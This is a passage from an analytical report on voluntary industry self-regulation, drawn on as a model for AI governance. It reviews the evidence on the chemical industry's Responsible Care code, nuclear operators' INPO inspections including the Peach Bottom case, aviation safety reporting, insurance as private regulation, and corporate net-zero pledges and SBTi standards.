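Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's method relies on companies joining as a whole while each plant has its own emissions. Suppose Dow faces strong local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then takes less extra effort, because Dow has to do part of the work anyway. Membership also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, where the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change emissions. If the Louisiana plant gets cleaner when such outside pressure brings Dow into the programme, the code is a likely cause. For companies with only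 one plant, the researchers used other instruments, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

The instruments can fail if, for example, engineers in New Jersey share a new technique with colleagues in Louisiana, because pressure in New Jersey then does reduce pollution in Louisiana. Statistical tests found no sign of such problems, but they can't rule them out.

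People quote quite different results from this research because it appeared first as a working paper and later in a published version. Both cover 1988 to 2001 and weight emissions by toxicity. Each effect is the difference between a member's plant and a statistically comparable plant whose owner had not joined.

| Version | Plants | What it measures | Estimated effect of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
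| Working paper, main estimate | 2,735 | Air pollution per employee | About 5 percent higher, not significant (range −2 to +12 percent) |
| Working paper, some estimates by period | 2,735 | Air pollution per employee | 7 to 9 percent higher |
| Published version | 3,278 | Total pollution | 15.9 percent higher |
| Published version | 3,278 | Pollution intensity | 15.1 percent higher |

The published version uses a larger sample and a different main measure, so its 15.9 percent is not a correction of the earlier 7 to 9 percent. The figure estimates how much higher a member plant's pollution was than it would have been without membership, not how much it rose over time. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the published sample, so the estimate implies that membership set a plant back by roughly four years. None of the average estimates shows a reduction. It is much less certain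 that the code increased pollution, because the size and even the statistical significance of the increase depend on the version.

Responsible Care looks better in the simple averages. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. But members started out much dirtier, and King and Lenox had found that dirty plants tend to improve faster whoever owns them. A fair comparison has to match plants that started from a similar position, and in that comparison the members' advantage disappears.

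### Why accidents may be different

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3 percent reduction. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, list 304 accidents, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had more of these accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, and the reduction appears only after the model adjusts for which firms joined.

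This adjustment used the share of a company's toxic releases covered by strict federal rules for hazardous air pollutants. A company that had to install filters anyway could cheaply keep the code's promises on pollution, so it was more likely to join. A filter that burns off fumes does little to prevent falls or explosions, so the rules should not have affected accidents directly.

The 69 percent figure calls for some caution. It was significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually want. It also implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the code, almost four times the rate at other plants. That is a big gap, even though members' plants were larger and probably more dangerous. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar outsiders, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or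 a little under 30 percent when set against the members' recorded rate. That would still be a substantial benefit, worth about $180 million a year by their calculation.

If the code did reduce accidents but not pollution, the most likely explanation is that accidents harm the company more directly. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance and legal bills. Many of the toxic releases in the federal inventory were legal, and the people who breathed them lived outside the plant grounds. Managers can also prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, whereas cutting emissions often requires new equipment. The code encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign reports and discuss them with their peers.

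Research on other parts of the code fits this explanation. Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized companies, which differed widely in how seriously they took the code inside their own plants. But all 16 had begun to inspect the safety practices of the carriers that transported their chemicals. The carriers had to do much of the work to meet the members' demands.

Managers may also have given priority to safety because the code was a response to Bhopal. The estimated effect was larger for accidents linked to the code's own rules or to chemical processes, such as leaks and fires, but this fits the cost explanation equally well. Part of the contrast between the accident and pollution results may be statistical. Serious accidents are rare, the two estimates for accidents differ by a factor of more than four, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The accident results are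 good reason to doubt that the code was merely for show, but they are less certain than the finding that it did not reduce pollution.

### The move to outside certification

The American association strengthened its oversight in small steps. The table is based on Nash's account, except for the date certification became compulsory, which comes from Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna's *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019).

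| Year | What the association required or offered | Years after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | All members must adopt the code, with no deadline. Only a consultant sees each firm's progress | 0 |
| 1994 | Members may ask for an outside review of their management systems | 5 |
| 1996 | Members must carry out every practice by the end of 1999. A board committee learns the names of firms that lag | 7 |
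| 1998 | Each member must set at least one performance goal and report publicly on it | 9 |
| 2000 | The board decides to rank members on some parts of the code and show them the ranking | 11 |
| 2005 | Third-party certification becomes compulsory | 16 |

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger date the certification requirement to 2002. The dates probably differ because the association announced the rule that year and gave members time to comply.

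The optional reviews of the 1990s were fairly lenient. A consultant hired by the association put together a team of chemical managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had, for instance, a written plan for transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. By July 2000, about half of the members had had a review.

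Pressure for something stricter came from within the industry and from customers. King and Lenox report that by 1998 industry leaders were openly calling the programme's performance disappointing. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association tried to persuade the carmakers that its code was at least as good, but Ford was sceptical of the association's reviews and insisted on an independent auditor. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the later rule, but it gave members a commercial reason to accept independent certification, which ten years of public criticism had not produced.

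The new rule was stricter because it applied to every member, including those that had avoided a review, and relied on independent certifiers. But it set no limits on emissions. Certification of a management system establishes that a firm sets goals, assigns responsibility and checks its own progress, so a plant with high emissions can still be certified.

To test whether the rule reduced pollution, Vidovic and colleagues followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no statistically significant effect either.

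Certification may still have helped. About half of the members had already had an optional review by 2000, and others probably prepared before the deadline, so some of the benefit may have come too early for a comparison around 2005 to detect. Accidents are also so rare that a study can easily miss a moderate improvement. Still, if a lack of outside checks had been the main reason for the code's poor record on pollution, compulsory certification should have produced a visible change. It seems more likely that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. The example of the clean and dirty firms assumed that an auditor could tell whether a firm was following the code, but an auditor has little to measure when the code sets no emission limit.

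### How far the code tightened

The American code became much more prescriptive. Members began with no deadline and no outside checks, and after 16 years they had to satisfy an independent certifier. The range of subjects was wide from the start and changed less. The performance level did not rise, because the American association never set one for emissions. The Canadian association moved faster, introducing outside verification ten years after it made the code a condition of membership. It had only about 70 companies to persuade, and their chief executives met every quarter in small regional groups, where those whose companies lagged had to explain why to their peers.

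The history partly supports the incrementalist claim. A nonbinding one-page statement grew into a detailed code with outside verification, and chemical associations in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000. But in the United States, researchers could not attribute any measurable fall in pollution to the stricter rules.

Fear of legislation helped start the code in Canada, as the theory of preemption predicts, and critics there later complained that the association was using the code to argue against stronger government powers. In the United States, the best-documented pressure in the years before certification came from customers, who can buy elsewhere, whereas a trade association has difficulty punishing its own members.

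Chemical distributors felt this pressure sooner. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the safety of their distributors, and distributors grew tired of a different audit for every supplier. Their association had adopted its own code in 1991. In 1998 it voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm, and it expelled nine companies that refused. According to Nash, some manufacturers still thought these audits too weak because they checked only that procedures existed. A group of manufacturers then paid for a further inspection that described how workers at a distributor's site actually unloaded trucks.

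## Nuclear operators' inspections of one another after Three Mile Island

The companies that run America's nuclear power plants inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that they founded in 1979 and fund themselves. Inspectors watch crews at work as well as reading the procedures. INPO helped to remove a company's top executives before it was ten years old, whereas Responsible Care went more than ten years without expelling a member for ignoring its code. INPO is the best example incrementalists have of self-regulation becoming strict, although a federal agency with the power to close plants regulated the same companies throughout.

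### Why the operators founded it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident recommended strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence." The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December.

Nuclear operators acted together because one company's mistake could ruin them all. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a speech in which the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." A frightened public can do without nuclear power because electricity has other sources. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking, which governments consider too important to abandon after a crisis. The response to the 2011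 Fukushima accident supported the executives' fear. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, and several European countries decided to give up nuclear power.

Federal oversight also had a gap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had traditionally left plant management to the owners, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. INPO concentrated on training, supervision and the conduct of managers. Unlike the chemical association that ran Responsible Care, INPO does not lobby. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* quotes Jim Ellis, INPO's president in 2010, as saying that INPO legally cannot advocate for nuclear power.

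### How the inspections work

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, another presidential commission examined INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* reports that INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were operators' employees who joined for a single inspection and could not come from the company being inspected.

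The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week writing its report. It might spend another week going over the findings with INPO's president. On site, the inspectors examined operations, maintenance and engineering, and watched crews deal with simulated events. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to settle for doing only what was listed. The plant's managers then had to document what they would do about each problem, and INPO followed up most closely with the worst performers.

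INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent had a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or a 4. INPO had last given a 5 in the late 1980s.

At INPO's annual conference, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One executive, whom Taylor and Wolak quote from Joseph Rees's history of INPO, called this "management by embarrassment" and attributed its success to chief executives' egotism. At the dinner for all the conference's guests, INPO announced only the sites with a 1.

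Grades also affected the cost of insurance. Operators insure their plants against damage, decontamination costs and interruptions to power through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's offices, and NEIL charged lower premiums for sites with the best ones. No operator had ever left INPO, but one that did would have had to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight. The Oil Spill Commission expected that, in practice, NEIL's board would have quickly discussed ending the operator's cover.

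INPO could not order a plant to close, but it met with the NRC four times a year and notified the agency when it found serious problems at a plant.

### Peach Bottom

INPO was gentler at first. It sent its evaluations to every operator, hoping to shame poor performers. But chief executives worried about the risks of frank documents, and Rees found the early reports tactful and restrained. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis credits this change with more candid discussion of problems.

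Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested how far INPO would go. The fullest record is a letter that Zack Pate, then INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988). The table is based on that letter, except for the fine, which the NRC recorded, and the public rebuke, which comes from the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

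| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and warns the chief executive | |
| December 1985 | Inspects earlier than normal and gives the lowest grade, 5 | |
| April to June 1986 | Checks progress at the plant; Pate meets the two top executives | Criticises management and fines the company $200,000 |
| October to November 1986 | Inspects early again and raises the grade to 4 | Chairman meets the chief executive privately |
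| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
| August to September 1987 | Tells a board committee that improvements are unlikely to last; lowers the grade to 5 | Questions the recovery plan; chairman rebukes the executives in public |
| January 1988 | Calls for major changes in the company's management | |

The early warnings show that INPO judged plants against one another. After the 1984 inspection, an INPO official told the company that Peach Bottom's improvement was slow "relative to the rest of the industry." A plant could therefore fall behind without getting any worse. Each plant's progress raised what INPO expected of the others, so the standard tightened without anyone having to negotiate a new edition of a code.

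The Oil Spill Commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut Peach Bottom. Pate's letter gives a different account. In late 1986 the Philadelphia Electric Company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They reported the operators' conduct to the company's managers without result, then went to the NRC. The agency closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem. By then INPO had been warning the company for more than two years, and the plant had kept running for 15 months after receiving the lowest possible grade.

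INPO's inspectors had also missed how bad conditions were at the plant. They raised its grade in the autumn of 1986, but the company's investigation later found that nearly all the control room operators had allegedly slept or been inattentive at some time in the months before the shutdown. Plants send INPO their data before a visit, so crews know when inspectors are coming. The company at first refused to let INPO see the records of its investigation, but gave way after Pate insisted. The records included reports of video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

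INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Pate told the board committee that the situation was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He objected that the company had punished operators and plant managers but nobody at its headquarters. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners, and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Taylor and Wolak report that the board pushed other top managers into early retirement and that their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

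INPO's enforcement had clearly hardened, from writing diplomatic reports to demanding new management, a demand it shared with the company's insurer and regulator. But much of its leverage came from the NRC, whose approval the company needed to restart the plant. In January 1986, a grade of 5 had led to a meeting and a stern letter. By 2010, according to the Oil Spill Commission, the same grade would itself trigger a shutdown.

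### How much safer did the plants become?

Ellis told the Oil Spill Commission that a typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 percent by 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none. Workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO's own index of plant performance, which combines measures such as output and automatic shutdowns, almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

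Several other changes could have produced these gains, and Taylor and Wolak describe most of them:

- **Ownership.** The number of companies operating nuclear plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, and the large operators spread common procedures across their plants.
- **Prices.** In 1988 California's regulator fixed a price for power from the Diablo Canyon plant that was well above its running costs, so every extra hour of operation was profitable. Other states introduced similar schemes, and competitive wholesale markets later had the same effect.
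- **Federal regulation.** The NRC also changed its oversight after Three Mile Island, and placed more emphasis on human performance.

Operators had a strong commercial reason to take INPO's advice, whereas a chemical company seldom earns anything by releasing less pollution. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that raises its output from 63 to 91 percent of the maximum produces about 2.45 million more megawatt-hours a year (0.28 × 1,000 × 8,760). At a price of $50 per megawatt-hour and running costs of $15, which Taylor and Wolak give for around 2011, the gain is about $86 million a year. INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to less than $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

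Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, who estimated the chance that a running reactor would stop unexpectedly. That chance declined faster after 1979, and it fell most at the plants that had been least reliable. Most of the mergers and the competitive markets came too late to explain these early improvements. The pattern is consistent with INPO concentrating on poor performers, but the worst plants also had the most room to improve. Timing cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both began to press for better management after the same accident. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no outsiders to compare with its members.

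These measures also describe reliability better than the risk of a disaster. A reactor can run for years without an unplanned shutdown while a fault in its emergency equipment goes unnoticed. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), the Project on Government Oversight complained that the NRC had yet to verify 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made. High output can even be a bad sign if managers keep a reactor running when they should stop it. Taylor and Wolak warn that competitive markets can tempt owners to do this, since prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011.

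The absence of another major accident is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true risk had been one such accident per 3,000 years of reactor operation, a hundred reactors running for 30 years would have had a 37 percent chance of avoiding one by luck alone.

INPO probably deserves some credit for the improvement, but nobody can say how much. The best evidence of its influence is a World Nuclear News report that in its first 15 years INPO sometimes persuaded operators to close plants, or delay starting them, until they had dealt with a safety problem. Those companies gave up revenue, which they were unlikely to do if they could simply ignore INPO.

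### Secrecy and candour

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out its INPO grade, and outside researchers cannot easily check whether the grades predict accidents or whether INPO's inspectors have become more lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times said that INPO's inspections are not rigorous enough, and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

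The dispute over secrecy reached the courts after the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC in 1984 for reports in which INPO analysed incidents at nuclear plants. INPO gave the agency these reports on condition that it would not pass them on, and the NRC refused the request. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) traces the eight years of litigation that followed. INPO relied on candid comments from plant employees, and a trial judge accepted that the NRC would get better information if INPO supplied it willingly. In 1991 an appeals panel asked for testimony from ordinary employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk. The full court set that decision aside. It ruled by seven votes to four that information a company gives the government voluntarily stays confidential if the company would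 not normally publish it, so it did not have to decide whether secrecy made employees more candid.

INPO's history provides some evidence that confidentiality made it more candid. Its reports were bland when every operator could read them, whereas Pate's letters to Philadelphia Electric were blunt. Ellis lists confidentiality as one source of INPO's ability to hold operators to account, along with numerical grades and insurance rates. But the bluntest letter had its effect only after INPO insisted on showing it to others. Confidentiality also kept the public from learning in January 1986 that INPO had put Peach Bottom in its lowest category. When campaigners later asked for formal hearings on the origins of the plant's problems, the NRC declined, partly because INPO had already reported on them.

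A reasonable compromise would be to publish the grades, perhaps after a delay, and keep interviews and detailed findings private. Operators might then press inspectors to raise grades, as they once pressed them to soften reports. INPO has guarded against that by keeping grades private, but this means asking the public to trust it.

### Aviation's voluntary reports

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied voluntary safety programmes in aviation and nuclear power and found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both. They argue that such programmes can use expertise and resources that firms already have. Five of their recommendations are for industry consortia and two are for national regulators, so they see a role for governments in making voluntary programmes work.

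Aviation staff can report their own mistakes to a confidential database, as the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) describes. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an amateur pilot describes filing such a report with NASA, which runs one of these systems. Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction to "remain clear" of some restricted airspace, and the pilot flew into a corner of it. An inspector probably would not have discovered the cause, but the pilot had a reason to explain it because the system collects lessons and does not grade anyone. However, *Safe for Whom?* also argues that confidential reports have to produce lessons that everyone can read, and INPO's incident reports went only to the industry and the NRC.

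Programmes for sharing safety information need few sanctions because companies often benefit directly from what they learn. Hart (2011), in *Aviation Lesson Learned*, told nuclear executives that aviation's programmes had both reduced risk and raised productivity. Such programmes are also easier to imitate than INPO's inspections, because a company can share information about incidents without letting its rivals inspect it, grade it or influence what it pays for insurance. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a consortium of AI developers, names aviation and nuclear energy as industries to learn from when it discusses sharing safety information.

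### Insurers as private regulators

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance makes firms safer. Insurance creates moral hazard, just as membership of a lax code does. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more, requiring customers to pay part of any loss, or refusing coverage. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard.

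Suppose, for example, that a firm with $1 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of damage. A safety measure that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance and reduce the expected damage by $50 million a year, so it is well worth having. But the firm can lose no more than its $1 billion, so it does not buy the measure, which would reduce its own expected loss by only $5 million a year.

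If a law makes the firm carry $5 billion of insurance, the measure cuts the insurer's expected claims from $50 million to $25 million a year. If the insurer inspects the firm and passes on the saving, the premium falls by $25 million, which covers the cost of the measure. If the insurer does not inspect, the premium stays the same and the firm still doesn't have enough reason to act. The firm also has less reason than before to prevent smaller accidents that the policy covers in full.

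Insurers have often failed in practice. Trout notes that some have charged too little to win customers, and others have encouraged box-ticking or helped clients avoid liability by hiding information. Rare disasters are also hard to price because insurers have few past claims to learn from.

American nuclear operators had insurance before the Three Mile Island accident, but they did not create a body to police one another until afterward. American Nuclear Insurers covered their liability to the public, and a 1975 amendment to federal law made all operators share the excess losses from a major accident at any plant. Trout suggests that the later system worked better partly because NEIL is a mutual, whose customers pay for one another's losses and can vote on its board. Its customers also pay premiums in advance, while the 1975 scheme collected money only after a disaster. The explanation is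 plausible, but the comparison is rough because NEIL insures a different kind of loss and the operators set it up after an accident had frightened all of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, although it did not fund his research.

NEIL also gets much of its information about plants from INPO's inspectors. Without them, it would have more trouble judging which operators deserve a lower premium.

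### Self-policing without a strong regulator

The Oil Spill Commission thought oil companies could adapt INPO's methods but saw obstacles. Nuclear operators ran a few known designs at fixed sites, and federal rules covered everything from construction to maintenance. Drilling companies were more varied, moved between locations and worried about showing their technology to competitors. The Commission also insisted that self-policing could only supplement government oversight. Trout reports a similar view among scholars of INPO, who argue that the continuing threat of stricter regulation helps keep its system working.

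Two voluntary programmes without that support failed. One began in 2004, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, let large investment banks assess their own risks. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed."

The other involved electric utilities, the same industry that founded INPO. Utilities that had opposed rules on the toxic ash from power stations followed an industry group's voluntary action plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back from regulating the waste. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

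## Corporate net-zero pledges and their interim targets

Responsible Care asked its members for a progress report every year, and INPO inspected each nuclear site about once every two years. By contrast, a company that promises in 2021 to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 may not have to show much progress for decades. Net-zero pledges largely confirm Hubinger's view that companies accept strict terms most readily when the cost is far off, but making a pledge doesn't show that a company will keep it.

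### Promises that fall due later

A net-zero pledge with a deadline sets its final requirement at the start and postpones most of the cost, whereas a code of practice sets current requirements that later editions may tighten. In principle, the pledge does not need to be tightened over time, because the strict terms are already in the text.

A company reaches net zero when it has cut its greenhouse gas emissions as far as it can and removes as much from the atmosphere as it still emits. An interim target is an earlier goal, such as halving emissions by 2030. Companies sort their emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from their own chimneys, boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy they buy. Scope 3 covers all the others, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the product. An oil company can run its offices and rigs on clean power and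 still have very large scope 3 emissions, because its customers burn the oil.

The further off a pledge's deadline is, the less the pledge costs a company in today's money. If keeping it will cost $100 million in 25 years, that is equivalent to about $15 million today at a discount rate of 8 percent a year (100 ÷ 1.08²⁵). The chief executive who signs it and most of the board will probably have retired by then, leaving their successors to pay for a pledge they got no credit for making. A law can also set distant targets, as European rules on car emissions do, but it sets the penalty for missing them in advance. Developers that left the upper levels of their AI frameworks blank postponed writing those commitments as well as paying for them.

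Delay matters for the climate because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted. A company that emits 100,000 tonnes a year and has 25 years to reach zero will emit 1.25 million tonnes along the way if it cuts steadily. If it makes no cuts for 20 years and then cuts steadily to zero in the last five, it will emit 2.25 million tonnes, or 80 percent more, and still meet its pledge. Interim targets are supposed to prevent such delay.

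A company that waits may still be sincere. *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) sets out three views of distant pledges. A pledge may be greenwash, meant to satisfy critics who cannot check it for years. The company may mean it but sensibly put off expensive decisions until it knows more about technology and government policy. Or the pledge may work as a hard but attainable goal that focuses managers' attention and leads to early changes. The first two views are difficult to tell apart because both predict that little will happen in the first few years.

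### What became of the targets for 2020

Most net-zero pledges fall due around 2050, so the best evidence on whether companies keep dated promises comes from older, more modest targets. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020 and whose own operations produced about 5 percent of the world's emissions. They used data from CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' climate disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. The average target was a 24 percent cut.

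| Outcome | How Jiang and colleagues defined it | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | The company reported that it had reached the target | 633 | 60.8 percent |
| Missed | The company was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not reached it | 88 | 8.5 percent |
| Disappeared | The company stopped reporting on the target before 2021 without having reached it | 320 | 30.7 percent |

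In 2017, Finnair announced that it would cut its carbon emissions intensity by about 17 percent from the 2013 level by 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements for 2020 did not mention this target but included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

Some companies probably dropped a target because they had adopted a more ambitious one. On average, the companies whose targets disappeared had cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the outcome for those whose missing target was for absolute emissions, and 63 percent of them would have missed it. If the same share applies to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 200 missed without reporting it, more than twice the 88 that missed while still reporting. The pandemic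 does not explain the disappearances, since only 15 percent of them happened in 2020.

The method is fairly generous to the companies, which reported their own progress. A company that met one target and dropped another counts as having met its target, and the sample leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP. Even so, a clear majority met their targets. The companies may have been unusually willing to do so, because they were larger and had better environmental records than others that report to CDP. The industries with the highest success rates, such as health care and finance, also have relatively little carbon to cut. In energy, 39 percent of companies let their targets disappear.

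Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, only three received press coverage for it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and only 26 of these acknowledged the failure. They found no significant reaction in share prices, no drop in environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage, and no increase in shareholder proposals. With only 88 failures, the study could have overlooked a small penalty but would probably have detected a large one. Media tone and environmental ratings had both improved when similar companies announced their targets, so a company could benefit from setting a target and face no detectable penalty for missing it.

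The three exceptions were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, which had all admitted the failure in their own reports. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by 4 to 6 percent relative to expectations around the time of the news articles, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two companies are too few to prove that the coverage hurt them. If it did, it hurt companies that had disclosed their failures, while those that kept quiet escaped coverage.

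More pressure on companies does not necessarily stop targets from disappearing. Targets disappeared more often in countries with a carbon price or compulsory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there faced more pressure to succeed, and that dropping a target therefore hurt them less than missing it. Fewer targets disappeared where the press was freer.

### The Science Based Targets initiative

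The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) exists partly to prevent companies from setting easy targets and assessing those targets themselves. It is a charity whose partners include CDP, the UN Global Compact and the conservation group WWF. It writes standards for corporate climate targets, and a subsidiary checks whether a company's target meets them.

*A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) describes how companies set targets through the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi). A company first commits publicly to setting a target, and SBTi lists its name on its website at once. The company then has 24 months to submit the target, so it gets some credit before it has to say what it will do. SBTi gives feedback, may ask for revisions, and publishes the result once it approves the target.

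Until February 2023, SBTi quietly deleted companies from its list if they missed the deadline. Kaspereit rebuilt the earlier lists from archived web pages and found that a researcher using only the current list could miss up to a quarter of the early participants. In February 2023, SBTi began to keep the names of companies that missed the deadline for near-term targets and label them "commitment removed". It extended the label to net-zero commitments in March 2024.

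Of 590 companies that had made net-zero pledges in a Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) campaign, 239 did not submit plans in time, according to Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies*. They included Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart. By July 2025, only 17 of the 239 had obtained approval for a net-zero target, according to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, these companies set a course without SBTi* (2025).

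Nearly 60 percent of these companies had near-term climate targets, edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* noted, and 54 percent of companies in an SBTi survey called scope 3 emissions a major barrier. An SBTi spokesperson told Trellis that the companies had joined the campaign before the net-zero standard existed. About 40 percent did not follow through once it was published. Unilever said it still intended to reach net zero by 2039, under a different definition. Like Microsoft and Procter & Gamble, it had also signed The Climate Pledge, which Amazon co-founded and which commits companies to net zero by 2040. SBTi lets a company use carbon removals for only about the last 10 percent of its emissions, while The Climate Pledge sets no upper limit and accepts a wider range of offsets. A company that finds one standard too strict can therefore keep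 a net-zero pledge under a looser definition.

SBTi's procedures require a review of each standard every two to five years, so revision does not depend on a scandal. The first major revision of the net-zero standard took from April 2024 to May 2026 and included two public consultations. Version 2.0 takes effect on 31 January 2027, although companies may use the old rules for another year (SBTi, *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document*, 2026). The table draws on that document and on an independent comparison, Hans and Mooldijk's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026).

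| Subject | Version 1.3.1 (April 2026) | Version 2.0 (June 2026) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for reaching the targets | No requirement | Compulsory, with approval from the company's highest governing body | Stricter |
| Outside check of emissions figures | No requirement | Compulsory for larger companies | Stricter |
| Assessment of results when a target ends | No requirement | Compulsory | Stricter |
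| Support for carbon removal from 2035 | Recommended | Compulsory for larger companies, for at least 1 percent of emissions | Stricter |
| Net-zero target | Compulsory | Optional | Looser |
| Long-term scope 3 target | Compulsory | Optional in most cases | Looser |
| Remaining emissions that removals may cancel out at net zero | At most 5 to 10 percent in most sectors | No stated maximum | Looser |

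The Corporate Net-Zero Standard no longer requires a company to set a net-zero target. SBTi calculates that 42 percent of the sections in Version 2.0 are entirely new, but that figure doesn't show whether the standard got stricter. The standard is now more prescriptive about plans, reports and checks, but less strict about the end result a company must achieve.

SBTi also dropped a stricter rule on clean electricity between the drafts and the final text. A company can now buy certificates for solar power generated at noon and set them against the electricity it uses at midnight. The drafts would have required large users to match a growing share of their consumption with clean power generated in the same hour. The final version requires them to disclose how much they match, but reaching a set share only earns them optional recognition.

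There is a good argument for the new emphasis, which Watson (2026), SBTi's head of corporate standards, called a move "from ambition to real-world implementation" in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. A five-year target falls due while many of the people who set it are still in their jobs, and the assessment at the end makes it harder for the company to drop the target quietly. If distant pledges change little, losing them does little harm. The rules are weaker after the first five years. Hans and Mooldijk note that neither version requires a company to set another near-term target, and without a compulsory end point nothing in the rules commits it to continue. They also worry that the new choice of methods will make good and mediocre targets look alike. Even under the old rules, the fast-fashion company Shein received the same approval as H&M, though they consider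 the two companies' strategies substantially different in integrity.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

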